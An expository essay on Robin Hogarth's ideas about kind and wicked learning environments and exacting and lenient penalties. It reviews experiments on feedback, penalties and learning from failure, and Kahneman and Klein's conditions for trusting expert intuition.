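# Robin Hogarth on exacting and lenient learning, and when intuition can be trusted

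## Hogarth's theory: accurate or misleading feedback, heavy or light penalties

Robin Hogarth (1942–2024) was a psychologist who studied how people make judgments and decisions, and especially how experience shapes them. He is best known for arguing that an intuition is only as good as the feedback that formed it. Feedback here means anything a person observes after a judgment that bears on whether it was right. Someone with ten years of missing or misleading feedback may feel as sure of a quick impression as someone whose feedback was prompt and accurate, but only the second person has grounds for trusting it. The argument applies to any work in which people rely on experience, from medicine and hiring to forecasting how fast artificial intelligence will advance.

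Hogarth received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1972 and taught there from 1979 to 2001, before moving to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. His theory began in 1978, when he and the psychologist Hillel Einhorn showed that even in fairly simple tasks, people's own actions can distort the feedback they get. For instance, an employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth set out to explain where intuition comes from, how it works and whether people can trust it. He treated it as a normal part of thinking that people learn without noticing, and therefore can train.

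### Two systems of thought

Hogarth (2002) kept the book's definition of intuition in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*. People reach an intuitive response "with little apparent effort, and typically without conscious awareness", and with little or no deliberation. He attributed these responses to what he called the tacit system, which works automatically. The deliberate system handles thinking that takes effort and attention and whose steps a person can spell out, such as adding a column of figures.

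The two systems work together. Hogarth argues that people have some tacit response to everything they meet, even if only a vague feeling, and can overrule it by deliberate thought if they have not already acted on it. Attention is scarce, so they mostly let the response stand. Skills also move from one system to the other. In *Educar la intuición*, an essay for general readers, Hogarth (2003) describes an eleven-month-old boy walking across a room. His mother comes in and says his name, and he falls over because walking was taking all his attention. A few years later he will be able to walk and talk at once, and will no longer be aware of what walking involves.

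The theory's most important premise is that tacit learning never stops. People register how often things happen, and what tends to go with what, without meaning to and without checking whether they are seeing a fair sample. They usually cannot inspect the reasoning behind an intuition afterwards, but they can inspect the conditions under which they acquired it. Hogarth called these conditions the "learning structure" or "learning environment". They are what feedback arrives, how accurate it is, and how heavy the penalties for errors are.

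### Kind and wicked feedback

A learning structure is kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is missing, biased or misleading. Hogarth's standard example of a kind structure is a weather forecaster's job. She knows how weather systems develop, has current data, and soon finds out whether it rained. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, so it can't bias the feedback.

He contrasted the forecaster with a physician in a busy emergency room, an example he drew from conversations with doctors at a large urban hospital. The physician may know as much as she does, but he has to decide fast and mainly sees how the patient responds in the next few minutes or hours. Some patients go home and never come back. Others move to another department, and he seldom hears what became of them. He also treats patients based on his diagnosis, so the short-term feedback he gets partly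 results from his own decision. If a patient improves, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient might have improved anyway.

The third case introduced the idea of wickedness in the book. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell it from the medical author Lewis Thomas in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, so he went from patient to patient doing this and then predicted who would develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his fingers. Thomas judged him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, the New York cook who infected people without having symptoms herself.

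This physician received regular feedback, and it was accurate in a narrow sense, since the patients really did come down with typhoid. More experience would only have made him more confident. Hogarth therefore refused to treat years on the job, or the confidence that comes with them, as evidence of good judgment unless one also knows what kind of feedback the person received.

Most jobs fall between the forecaster's and the typhoid doctor's. To get a rough idea of where managers fall, Hogarth sent text messages at random moments to 24 executives over four to ten working days and asked about the last decision each had made. The executives said they had received, or expected to receive, feedback on about 65% of their decisions and none on the rest. Around a third of that feedback took a week or longer to arrive, and much of it was uninformative. Hogarth doubted that the results would generalise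 from such a small convenience sample.

Hogarth therefore advised people to choose where they learn and to seek feedback they would not otherwise get. The emergency physician cannot trace every patient, but he could follow up a well-chosen sample. Hogarth offered this and his other guidelines as hypotheses drawn from the research literature, not as tested remedies.

### Exacting and lenient penalties

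The accuracy of feedback is separate from exactingness, the severity of penalties for errors. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) defined exactingness in *Learning From Feedback*, published ten years before the book. They call a task exacting to the extent that departures from the best decision bring heavy penalties, and lenient to the extent that they do not.

Hogarth and colleagues gave the example of a student who gets a grade for an essay. The grade provides information about how to write a good essay, but it is also an evaluation of this one. A low mark might mean that the essay was poor or that the teacher marks harshly, and a student new to the class cannot tell which. They treated feedback as the product of what the person did, how the underlying system works, and how the result is evaluated. Two tasks could differ only in how they are scored. A person who made the same decisions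 in both would then receive different feedback, and might wrongly conclude that the tasks worked differently. The accuracy of feedback and the severity of penalties are therefore separate in principle, but a learner may find them hard to distinguish.

Feedback can be accurate or misleading, and penalties can be heavy or light, which gives four combinations. Two of the examples used here for these combinations are Hogarth's, but he did not make the judgments about their penalties. The other two examples are not his.

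A weather forecaster usually learns in a kind and lenient environment. If her forecast of tomorrow's high is off by two degrees, she finds out the next evening and suffers little for it. She can therefore try a different way of reading the charts and see whether her forecasts improve.

Glassblowing (not Hogarth's example) is kind and exacting. If a glassblower lets a piece cool too far before reheating it, the piece cracks in front of her. She gets very clear feedback but loses the morning's work.

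A penalty can shape what learners do next only if they experience it themselves. The typhoid doctor worked in a structure that was wicked and, for him, lenient. His error harmed his patients, but he suffered no penalty and gained a reputation from it. The emergency physician's mistakes can likewise be terrible for the patient without ever affecting the physician.

Selling insurance against market crashes (again not Hogarth's example) is a wicked and exacting task. The trader collects premiums month after month and looks skilled, because no crash has yet shown whether the premiums are high enough. When a crash comes, it can wipe out years of profit in a week.

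The typhoid case also shows why heavier penalties do not repair misleading feedback. If the hospital had fined the doctor for every wrong diagnosis, he would never have paid a fine. At the other extreme, penalties can be so light that they remove the feedback. In the task that Hogarth and colleagues designed in 1991, the score was the only feedback, so with the penalty set to zero, every decision would have earned the same perfect score, leaving nothing to learn from. Their experiments tested whether heavier penalties help people learn between those extremes.

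### Where people learn and where they apply the lesson

The original definition of wickedness does not fit the typhoid case well, since the doctor's observations were true. The 2015 revision by Hogarth and colleagues addresses this by comparing the learning setting, where a person picks up information about how things go together, with the target setting, where they use it to predict or choose. The structure is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

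The six cases share one example, a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. The manager has learned from past hires how scores relate to performance, and now applies that to new applicants.

In the simplest case the test predicted performance perfectly among past hires and does so among the new ones. Next comes a realistic version, in which scores and performance go together only loosely, because luck and much else also affect how people do. Both of these are kind. The other four are wicked:

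- **Missing data.** The company has never hired anyone who scored 10 or below, so the manager has no idea how such people perform.
- **A changed pool.** The local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates no longer apply, but the manager has not noticed.
- **Special treatment.** The people hired for their high scores also get excellent mentors. They do well, and the manager credits the test.
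- **An irrelevant cue.** The manager judges by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance in the job.

Missing data is the most common problem, and it has several names. Survivorship bias arises when failures are missing from the data. Would-be entrepreneurs overrate their chances because failed businesses are no longer visible, and fund companies quietly close their worst funds, which makes average returns look better than they were. Selection bias arises when someone picks an unrepresentative subset, as journalists do when they study only successful companies to learn what makes a company succeed. Special treatment covers self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the typhoid doctor's. He learned from patients he had touched but thought he was learning about patients in general.

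The changed pool is a less clear case than the others. The test may well rank the remaining applicants as accurately as ever, but the manager is likely to make the mistake of expecting as many strong candidates as before.

Random noise does not make a structure wicked, although Hogarth and colleagues grant that people can predict worse in a very noisy kind structure than in some wicked ones. Noise pushes the manager's errors in no particular direction. Small samples can still mislead, but with more hires the manager gets a better picture of the true relation, including how loose it is. When data are missing, another thousand hires who all scored above 10 would add no information about the people who scored below it. A person can correctly learn that an outcome is barely predictable and still be unable to predict it well, which is why the paper describes a kind structure as necessary but not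 sufficient for accurate intuition.

A changing world is often wicked, but not always. If people can learn the pattern of change in the first setting, they can apply it in the second. For example, anyone who has lived through a few years of changing seasons knows roughly what to expect next winter.

Under this distinction, the same experience can be kind for one question and wicked for another. The manager who has hired only high scorers is in a good position to predict how the next high scorer will do, but that experience doesn't show whether the company was right to turn the low scorers away.

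People rarely ask themselves such things. By default they assume that the future sample will resemble the past one, which is easy and often good enough. Even those who know that data are missing may have no obvious way to correct for this. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that people are typically unaware of the conditions in which they learned something, and uncritical of them. Some evidence suggests that these conditions cause much of the error. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people usually get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, which made the learning structure kind by design. The participants then answered quite accurately and were confident in their answers.

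The revision classifies learning structures by match alone and leaves out penalties. This makes the classification cleaner, but one of the paper's own examples suggests that it also loses something. In the "hot stove" effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001, a bad early experience makes people avoid an option, so they never find out whether the experience was typical. For example, a manager tries a new process, gets poor results straight away, and drops it for good. Hogarth and colleagues count this as a mismatch because the manager stopped learning too soon. But the penalty led to the mismatch. If it had been milder, the manager might have tried again and collected the missing evidence. So although the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the feedback are separate questions, a heavy penalty can turn a kind structure into a wicked one by discouraging people from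 trying again.

### When to trust intuition

This is not a reason to distrust intuition in general, because deliberate analysis can fail too. Hogarth gave the example in 2002 of a shopper at a supermarket checkout who vaguely expects to pay about $100, based on the look of the cart and past bills. The clerk adds up the prices and announces a total of $2,376.53. Adding up prices is the right method and normally gives the exact answer, but the clerk has put a decimal point in the wrong place. Deliberate analysis tends to be either exactly right or far off, while intuitive answers are seldom exactly right but, unless something biases them, are seldom far off.

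The choice therefore comes down to weighing two risks. One is the likely bias of the intuitive answer, which depends on whether the person learned in a kind or a wicked structure and on whether the few features they are reacting to are good guides in this case. The other is the chance that the person will not know the right method of analysis or will slip in applying it. Hogarth assumed that this chance grows with the analytical complexity of the task, for example with the number of variables and the difficulty of combining them. He then predicted which mode of thought would be more accurate at three levels of each:

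| Bias in the intuitive answer | Easy to analyse | Moderately complex | Hard to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Analysis | Analysis | No prediction |
| Medium | Analysis | Little difference | Intuition |
| Small or none | No difference | Intuition | Intuition |

An optical illusion belongs in the top left corner. One line looks longer than the other, and a person can check with a ruler whether it is. It makes no difference whether a person calculates two plus two or simply sees the answer.

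Hogarth acknowledged that nobody had tested the scheme as a whole, but he found support for parts of it, notably in an experiment that McMackin and Slovic published in 2000. They asked people to judge how much others would like certain advertisements and to estimate facts such as the length of the Amazon. Only some participants had to give reasons for their answers, which made their judgments about advertisements worse and their factual estimates better. This is consistent with the table if it is hard to say what makes an advertisement likeable, while a few explicit considerations are enough to improve a guess about a river. But Hogarth fitted the result to the scheme after the fact, and few studies had compared intuition directly with analysis.

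Hogarth's table also separates wickedness from complexity. One axis is the complexity of the task, and the other is the bias that people pick up from wicked feedback. People often use "wicked" to mean hard or complex, perhaps because planners call ill-defined problems with no agreed solution "wicked problems". The atmosphere is one of the most complex systems, yet the forecaster's learning structure is kind. The typhoid doctor had one of the most wicked learning structures on record, although feeling a patient's tongue and naming a disease is a simple routine. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay for business readers, draws a similar distinction in its title.

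In some tasks, both intuition and analysis are likely to go wrong. Hogarth's example was a person making a complicated investment in an unfamiliar field. The person's intuitions came from other settings and did not apply, and the person lacked the skill to work the problem through. Hogarth could not say whether intuition or analysis would lead to the larger error.

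## What experiments show about penalties and learning

In 1991, Hogarth and colleagues published five laboratory experiments on whether heavier penalties for errors help people learn. A bad score can reflect either a poor grasp of the task or harsh scoring, so the researchers gave people the same task and varied the penalty for errors.

### The task and the scoring rule

On each turn, participants saw the value of a variable called W, usually between about 55 and 85, and entered a number from 1 to 1,000. The correct number was 20 times W minus 1,020, plus a small random disturbance, so a W of 70 called for roughly 380. Participants were not told this formula. *Learning to Make Decisions* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1989) describes an earlier version with a cover story, in which participants ran a small business selling a perishable product, saw a temperature forecast each day and decided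 how many units to order.

After each decision the computer displayed a score:

points = 500 − a(Q − D)²

Q is the participant's number, D is the correct one, and a is the exactingness of the scoring. Because the rule squares the error, doubling the error quadruples the penalty. Participants knew they should maximise their points, but not how the computer calculated them.

| Scoring | a | Points for an error of 50 | Error at which the score falls to zero |
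|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01 | 475 | about 224 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 375 | 100 |
| Exacting | 0.50 | −750 | about 32 |

Points cannot be compared across these groups, so the researchers measured performance as 500 minus the average size of a person's errors. A performance of 394 means someone missed by 106 on average. Given the task's settings, someone who knew the rule perfectly would still miss by about 16 because of the random disturbance, and would perform at about 484. Someone who ignored W and entered 380 every time would perform at about 387.

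### Why moderate penalties might teach best

The researchers expected heavier penalties to help and to hurt. They help because the score then separates good decisions from bad ones more clearly, although each further increase adds less. They hurt because more of the scores are negative, and people respond to a negative score by trying something else. Under harsh scoring even a nearly correct approach loses points, so people abandon it. The model puts the two effects together:

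performance = k(b·a^λ − c·a)

Here b is the strength of the benefit, c is the strength of the harm, and k only sets the scale. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1, so the benefit grows more slowly as a increases, while the harm rises in proportion to a. If k, b and c all equal 1 and λ is one half, the benefit is the square root of a. Performance is then 0.09 when a is 0.01, peaks at 0.25 when a is 0.25, and returns to zero when a is 1.

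Incentives such as money increase both b and c in this model. People take more care over an approach that seems to be working, and search harder for another when theirs seems to be failing. If b′ and c′ are the values with incentives, then incentives improve performance when

(b′ − b)/(c′ − c) > a^(1−λ)

The right-hand side grows with a, so an incentive that helps under mild penalties can hurt under harsh ones. In the example, an incentive that raised b by 0.1 and c by 0.2 would help when a is below 0.25 and hurt when a is above 0.25.

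In the model, performance always peaks at some level of harshness, but the model doesn't predict which level. The researchers used it to make their argument precise and did not estimate b, c or λ from data. If performance had still been rising at the harshest level they tried, that result would also have fit the model, with the peak at a still harsher level.

### Did moderate penalties win?

Experiment 1 had 121 participants, recruited around the University of Chicago, who each made two rounds of 30 decisions. Half could earn a bonus of one cent for each point their average score was above zero, up to $5. The rest had no bonus.

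| Scoring | No bonus, both rounds | Bonus, both rounds | Everyone, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 289 | 359 | 350 |
| Moderate | 356 | 351 | 394 |
| Exacting | 319 | 301 | 339 |

By the second round, the moderate group was ahead of both others by more than chance would easily explain. Its members also understood the task better. The researchers graded written explanations of how the game worked, and the moderate group averaged 4.03, compared with 2.49 for the lenient group and 2.22 for the exacting group.

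The bonus raised performance by 70 points under lenient scoring. Under exacting scoring, performance fell from 319 to 301 with the bonus, a drop that was not statistically significant by itself. The bonus helped more under lenient scoring than under exacting scoring, and that difference was significant. This is decent evidence that incentives stop helping when penalties are harsh, but only weak evidence that they do harm.

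The advantage of moderate over lenient penalties is also narrower than the averages suggest. Moderate penalties beat lenient ones mainly among people who had no bonus. Among people with a bonus, second-round performance was nearly the same, at 386 under lenient scoring and 393 under moderate scoring. A score of 394 is hardly better than a person would get by entering 380 every time, although they would first have to discover that 380 is a good number.

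Some evidence supports the idea that harsh scoring makes people switch approaches too often. The researchers measured how much each person's answers varied for reasons unrelated to W. In the second round, this variation was 144 in the exacting group, 107 in the lenient group and 96 in the moderate group. By then, only 5% of the exacting group had an average score above zero, compared with 68% of the lenient group.

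But the harm might come from seeing negative scores rather than from the steepness of the penalties. If everyone had started each turn from 50,000 points instead of 500, the exacting group would have seen mostly positive scores, with the same penalty for each error. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledged in a note that what matters is whether people perceive the feedback as negative, but none of the five experiments varied the starting figure.

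### Targets, smoother bonuses and time to learn

Experiment 2, with 80 people, replaced the bonus with a target. The researchers told participants a false median score for earlier students, high for some participants and low for others. In the first round, participants given the high target did better than those given the low one under lenient scoring (299 against 280) and worse under exacting scoring (250 against 298), as the model predicts. In the second round, the pattern was no longer significant.

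In Experiment 3, the researchers paid another 80 people on a sliding scale, so that even poor performers earned something. Neither the bonus nor the severity of the penalties affected performance, and all four groups averaged between 316 and 325. The researchers had expected a bonus to matter less without a sharp line between success and failure. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Experiment 1, because the lenient group without a bonus faced the same conditions in both experiments but averaged 289 in the first and 316 in the third. With about 20 people per group, luck could account for part of the 70-point gain from the bonus in Experiment 1.

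In Experiment 4, 41 new participants spent two rounds under instructions to work out how the game worked and not to worry about their score. They then played a third round for a bonus, and the researchers compared them with people from the first two experiments who did the same:

| Experience in the first two rounds | Performance in the third |
|---|---|
| Told to learn how the game works | 397 |
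| Bonus | 385 |
| High target | 374 |
| No bonus | 359 |
| Low target | 332 |

People who had concentrated on learning clearly beat those with low targets, but not those who had played for a bonus all along. They could explain the rule better than the others, and took 54% longer. People who had trained under moderate penalties in Experiment 1 did about as well in the third round, scoring 415, and needed a third less time. The researchers nevertheless recommended that people practice with a focus on learning before they face real payoffs in situations such as financial trading, where nobody can adjust the penalties.

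### What changed when people saw the correct answer

If heavy penalties do harm because people cannot tell what a bad score means, then showing them the correct answer should remove the harm and leave the benefit. Experiment 5 tested this by displaying the correct number along with the score. The exacting group now did better than the lenient group, scoring about 483 against 460 in the second round and 486 against 465 in the third. The exacting group's scores were as high as anyone could expect in this task.

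Two things weaken the evidence for this reversal. The researchers recruited 90 people and dropped 11 as outliers, ten of them from the exacting conditions. Most of the 11 had finished in under 20 minutes and improved little or not at all. They may not have been trying, but harsh scoring may also have discouraged them, in which case the analysis excluded some of the people the penalties had harmed. The remaining members of the exacting group also spent longer on the task, and when the researchers adjusted for time, the effect of exactingness disappeared. The penalties may have helped by making people take more time, but the same extra time might have helped just as much under lenient scoring.

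Being given the correct answer made a much larger difference than the penalties. Second-round performance under lenient scoring was 350 in Experiment 1 and about 460 in Experiment 5. Only one of the dropped participants came from a lenient condition, so the exclusions cannot explain the rise. Harsh scoring was associated with about 20 more points.

*Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* (Haffke and Hübner, 2015) reports a similar result with a different task. Participants repeatedly chose between two lotteries. Without feedback, most picked the one with the better chance of winning and largely ignored how much they could win. Seeing the outcome of each gamble did not change this. Participants weighed both the chances and the amounts only when the researchers told them whether each choice had been the better lottery.

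A search of PubMed finds no direct replication of the 1991 experiments, but PubMed centres on medicine and the life sciences and misses some psychology journals. The evidence for moderate penalties comes mainly from Experiment 1, the only one of the five that assigned people to a moderate condition. All five used the same task, in which participants could take notes and scroll back through earlier turns. Hogarth and colleagues thought this kind of task encourages analysis, and they left open whether their findings would hold when people rely on intuition.

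### Does failure make people stop paying attention?

The 1991 model assumes that people react to bad scores by searching for a better approach, but they might stop paying attention instead. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) tested this with questions that had only two answers, so that being wrong was as informative as being right. In one version, participants guessed which of two unfamiliar symbols stood for an animal. Whatever they picked, the computer told some people that every guess was right and others that every guess was wrong. All participants then had to say which of the same two symbols stood for a non-living object.

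Across five studies, 1,674 participants learned less after their own failures than after their own successes. They learned equally well from other people's failures and successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that personal failure threatens people's self-esteem and makes them tune out.

*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that repeated the symbol task with a total of 520 online workers. In the first, participants who could earn 50 cents per correct test answer got 88% right after success and 52% after failure, about what guessing would produce. Others started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, so the payoffs were identical. They got 79% right after success and 70% after failure, and this gap was not significant. In the second experiment, the gap was 25 points when the correct answer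 was not displayed and 10 points when it was, although the evidence that the display caused this difference was weaker.

The explanation based on self-esteem has weaker support. In *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, Gok and Fyfe (2022) tested 203 students, who scored 94% after success and 72% after failure. But in their second experiment, people who had failed did not report a greater threat to their self-esteem than people who had succeeded. Gok and Fyfe suspected that a change they had made to the display had confused some participants.

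*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants. The usual gap in learning between people who failed and people who succeeded appeared whether the researchers led them to expect an easy task or a hard one. The gap disappeared when the task followed a rule and participants were briefly taught that rule after the feedback. In some of those conditions, people who had failed learned new material better than people who had succeeded.

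The symbol task has a serious problem, however. Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, pointed out that its scoring rewards people for sticking to a hunch after success and penalises them for it after failure. Someone who ignores the feedback and still thinks the first symbol looks like an animal will pick the second symbol as the non-living object on the test. This answer counts as correct if the computer had told them their first guess was right, and as wrong if it had told them their guess was wrong.

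A modest tendency to stick to a hunch is enough to produce the original result. If half of the answers reflect real learning, and people stick to their hunch on 70% of the others, they will score 85% after success (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 65% after failure (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), even though both groups have learned the same amount. Spiller also ran the task on 395 people with no feedback, and labelled them "success" or "failure" only after they had finished. The success group scored 86% and the failure group 11%.

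A reply to Spiller in *Psychological Science* accepts that consistency explains the results of some experiments, but argues that it doesn't explain those of the original task, where people receive new information and have no reason to stay with their first intuition. This seems only a partial answer, because Spiller's argument concerns people who did not absorb the new information. Fishbach's later review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), says that both tendencies operate at once in this task and are hard to separate.

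The same problem affects the finding about losses, but averaging the two groups cancels out the bias if people learn equally from success and failure. In the experiment by Keith and colleagues, the average was about 70% for people who stood to gain money and 75% for people who stood to lose it, and the difference was not significant. The threat of a loss may have changed how people answered without clearly improving what they learned.

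Even if failure teaches less than success, that is no reason to protect learners from mistakes. Fishbach notes that people who try to answer a question before seeing the solution learn more than those who read both together. But it is also a mistake to expect failure to teach by itself. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024) reports 11 studies in which people overestimated how often others recover from failure, for example how many professionals who fail a licensing exam pass the retest.

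### Making feedback kind by design

Neither the number task nor the symbol task was designed to test the effect of misleading feedback, such as when a poor method succeeds by luck. In *Learning in a noisy world*, Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026) propose experiments on this and so far report pilot results. In one pilot, 412 people read the same message from a buyer asking for a discount. Those told it had worked rated it as more informative about how to negotiate than those told it had failed (3.46 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). People who trust success this much may be slow to notice when it was due to luck.

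Hogarth's later experiments changed the feedback and did not study penalties. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) compared judgments based on a description of a problem with judgments based on experience of its outcomes. In the birthday problem, for example, most people who read that there are 23 people in a room guess that two of them are unlikely to share a birthday. The chance is slightly better than even, but working that out takes some skill with probabilities. Someone with a simulator can press a button repeatedly, each time seeing whether a random group of 23 contains a match. After 100 presses they will usually have seen between 40 and 60 matches, and can tell without a formula that the odds are about even.

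An earlier working paper by Soyer and Hogarth, *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, describes two experiments. In the first, participants with differing amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems with and without simulated experience, so the researchers could compare different people as well as the same people under both conditions. In the second, participants interpreted a regression analysis, a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with others. Participants gave accurate and confident answers with simulated experience, a result Hogarth and colleagues later cited in support of making feedback kind.

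Simulation gives people plenty of experience without the gaps of ordinary life, but someone must already know how the outcomes arise. This knowledge is easy to get for birthdays and much harder for markets. A simulator of investment returns that left out crashes would make its users as overconfident as a trader who has sold crash insurance only in quiet years.

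## What studies of professionals show about trustworthy intuition

Professionals rarely have a simulator to practise on. They learn from the cases their work brings them, and researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust the resulting intuitions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were on opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts who decide well under pressure. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that, after working together for several years, they agreed on most of the points they had expected to dispute.

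### Fire commanders, nurses and formulas

Klein and his colleagues began by studying how commanders of firefighting companies could choose well without time to compare options. Commanders usually came up with a single plan, although the researchers had guessed they would weigh two. They based the plan on patterns they had learned over more than a decade, then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, they went ahead. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and they turned to another plan only if that was too difficult.

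Other researchers in the same tradition studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they knew. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of signs, some new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them.

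These studies are better evidence of how experts decide than of how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and treat the best practitioners as the standard, but even the best practitioner in a group can do worse than a simple formula.

Kahneman's side judged professionals against formulas. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical rules. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman read Meehl's book the following year, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Interviews convinced him that he knew how each candidate would turn out, but figures from the training school showed that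 the assessments had almost no predictive value. This feedback was accurate, but it came as statistics about many candidates and did not weaken his impression of the next one.

A review from 2000, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, covered 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

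Kahneman and Klein do not take this as proof that clinicians are inept. Most of the tasks were noisy and offered only weak cues. A formula can detect weak cues and weigh them the same way every time, and people are bad at both. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied much the same rule consistently.

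### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein both accept the view of the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. This works only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn them.

The first condition for trusting an intuition is that the environment has enough validity, meaning stable relations between cues a person could observe and what happens next. The second is that the person has had enough opportunity to learn those relations, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

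An environment can have high validity and still involve a lot of luck. A poker player can lose a hand after betting well, but good bets pay off over time. Kahneman and Klein rate firefighting and medicine as fairly high in validity. They rate validity as close to zero for predicting an individual stock's price, because if public information showed that the stock was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up.

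Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition meets the conditions for trusting it. Suppose someone hears that Julie, a graduating student, could read fluently at age four, and has to guess her grade average. Most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. That answer feels the same as a skilled one. People tend to feel confident when their information forms a coherent story, even if the information is flimsy.

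### Which professionals have real skill

Kahneman and Klein found support for their conditions in a review that the psychologist James Shanteau published in 1992. Shanteau sorted professions by whether studies had found real expertise in them:

| Expertise found | Poor performance found | Both found |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

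He then looked for what separated the successful professions from the others. His list included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and he added that it helps if the thing being judged does not keep changing. He looked for these features after he knew how each profession had performed, so the lists illustrate the two conditions but do not test them independently.

The last column shows what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others. They believe most professions are like this. For example, auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

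Professionals' intuition can be trustworthy on one question but not on another that sounds almost the same. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that financial analysts can estimate what a company's stock is worth, because earnings and market conditions are good guides. Predicting whether the price will rise is close to impossible, because other analysts have already used the same information. An analyst who is often right about a stock's value may reasonably feel like an expert and wrongly carry that confidence over to predicting its price. Feedback can make this worse. Kahneman notes that professionals often get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous.

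### What Kahneman and Klein took from Hogarth

Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that others named these two conditions first, and list Hogarth's 2001 book among the works that anticipated their conclusions. They adopt his word "wicked" for environments where feedback is misleading, and retell the case of the typhoid doctor. They also cite his 1978 paper with Einhorn on why confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, and a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth on how much less accurate people are than formulas because of inconsistency. But they do not use his distinction between exacting and lenient tasks or cite the 1991 experiments.

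Low validity and wicked feedback can both lead to bad intuitions, but for different reasons. In a low-validity environment there is little to learn, so someone who guesses coin flips never improves, even with perfectly accurate feedback. In a wicked environment there may be a lot to learn, but people draw the wrong lesson from the feedback. Larrick and Feiler describe a shop manager who uses past sales to decide how much to order. She knows exactly what demand was if stock is left over, but if everything sells out, she knows only that demand was higher than her order. Over time, people in this position underestimate demand, even with training in supply management and incentives to be accurate.

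The two problems need different remedies. The manager can record how many customers ask for something that has sold out, and her estimates should improve. More records won't help the person guessing coin flips, who can only learn to stop trusting the guesses. People often fail to learn even that, because some of them succeed by chance and mistake their luck for skill. Kahneman and Klein say the financial industry offers many examples.

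### Do personal risks make experts more careful?

Kahneman and Klein discuss penalties only briefly in their 2009 paper. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman had in mind, perhaps partly because overconfidence posed "direct personal risks" to them. Kahneman and Klein add that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their field. A structural engineer, for example, knows when to ask a chemical engineer.

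This is an impression from years of fieldwork, and the paper gives no measurements to support it. The professions the paper describes also have standard methods and clear feedback, either of which could explain why their members know their limits. Isolating the effect of personal risk would require comparing people who receive the same feedback but face different consequences for being wrong. Selection is another possible explanation, since overconfident people may not last long in dangerous jobs.

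Weather forecasters are very good at knowing how much they know, though they usually suffer little for a wrong forecast. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. This suggests that good feedback can keep people's confidence accurate without heavy penalties, which is a problem for the idea that personal risk is what matters. Penalties may help too, since in the 1991 experiments harsh scoring went with better performance once people could see the correct answers.

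Lucky outcomes can also encourage overconfidence. In a joint interview with McKinsey, Kahneman argued that companies tend to promote people who took large risks and got lucky. In hindsight, both these leaders and their colleagues see the success as evidence of the leaders' sound instincts. Klein agreed that senior executives are good at making others confident in their judgment, even when it has no strong basis.

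### Is long-term political forecasting impossible?

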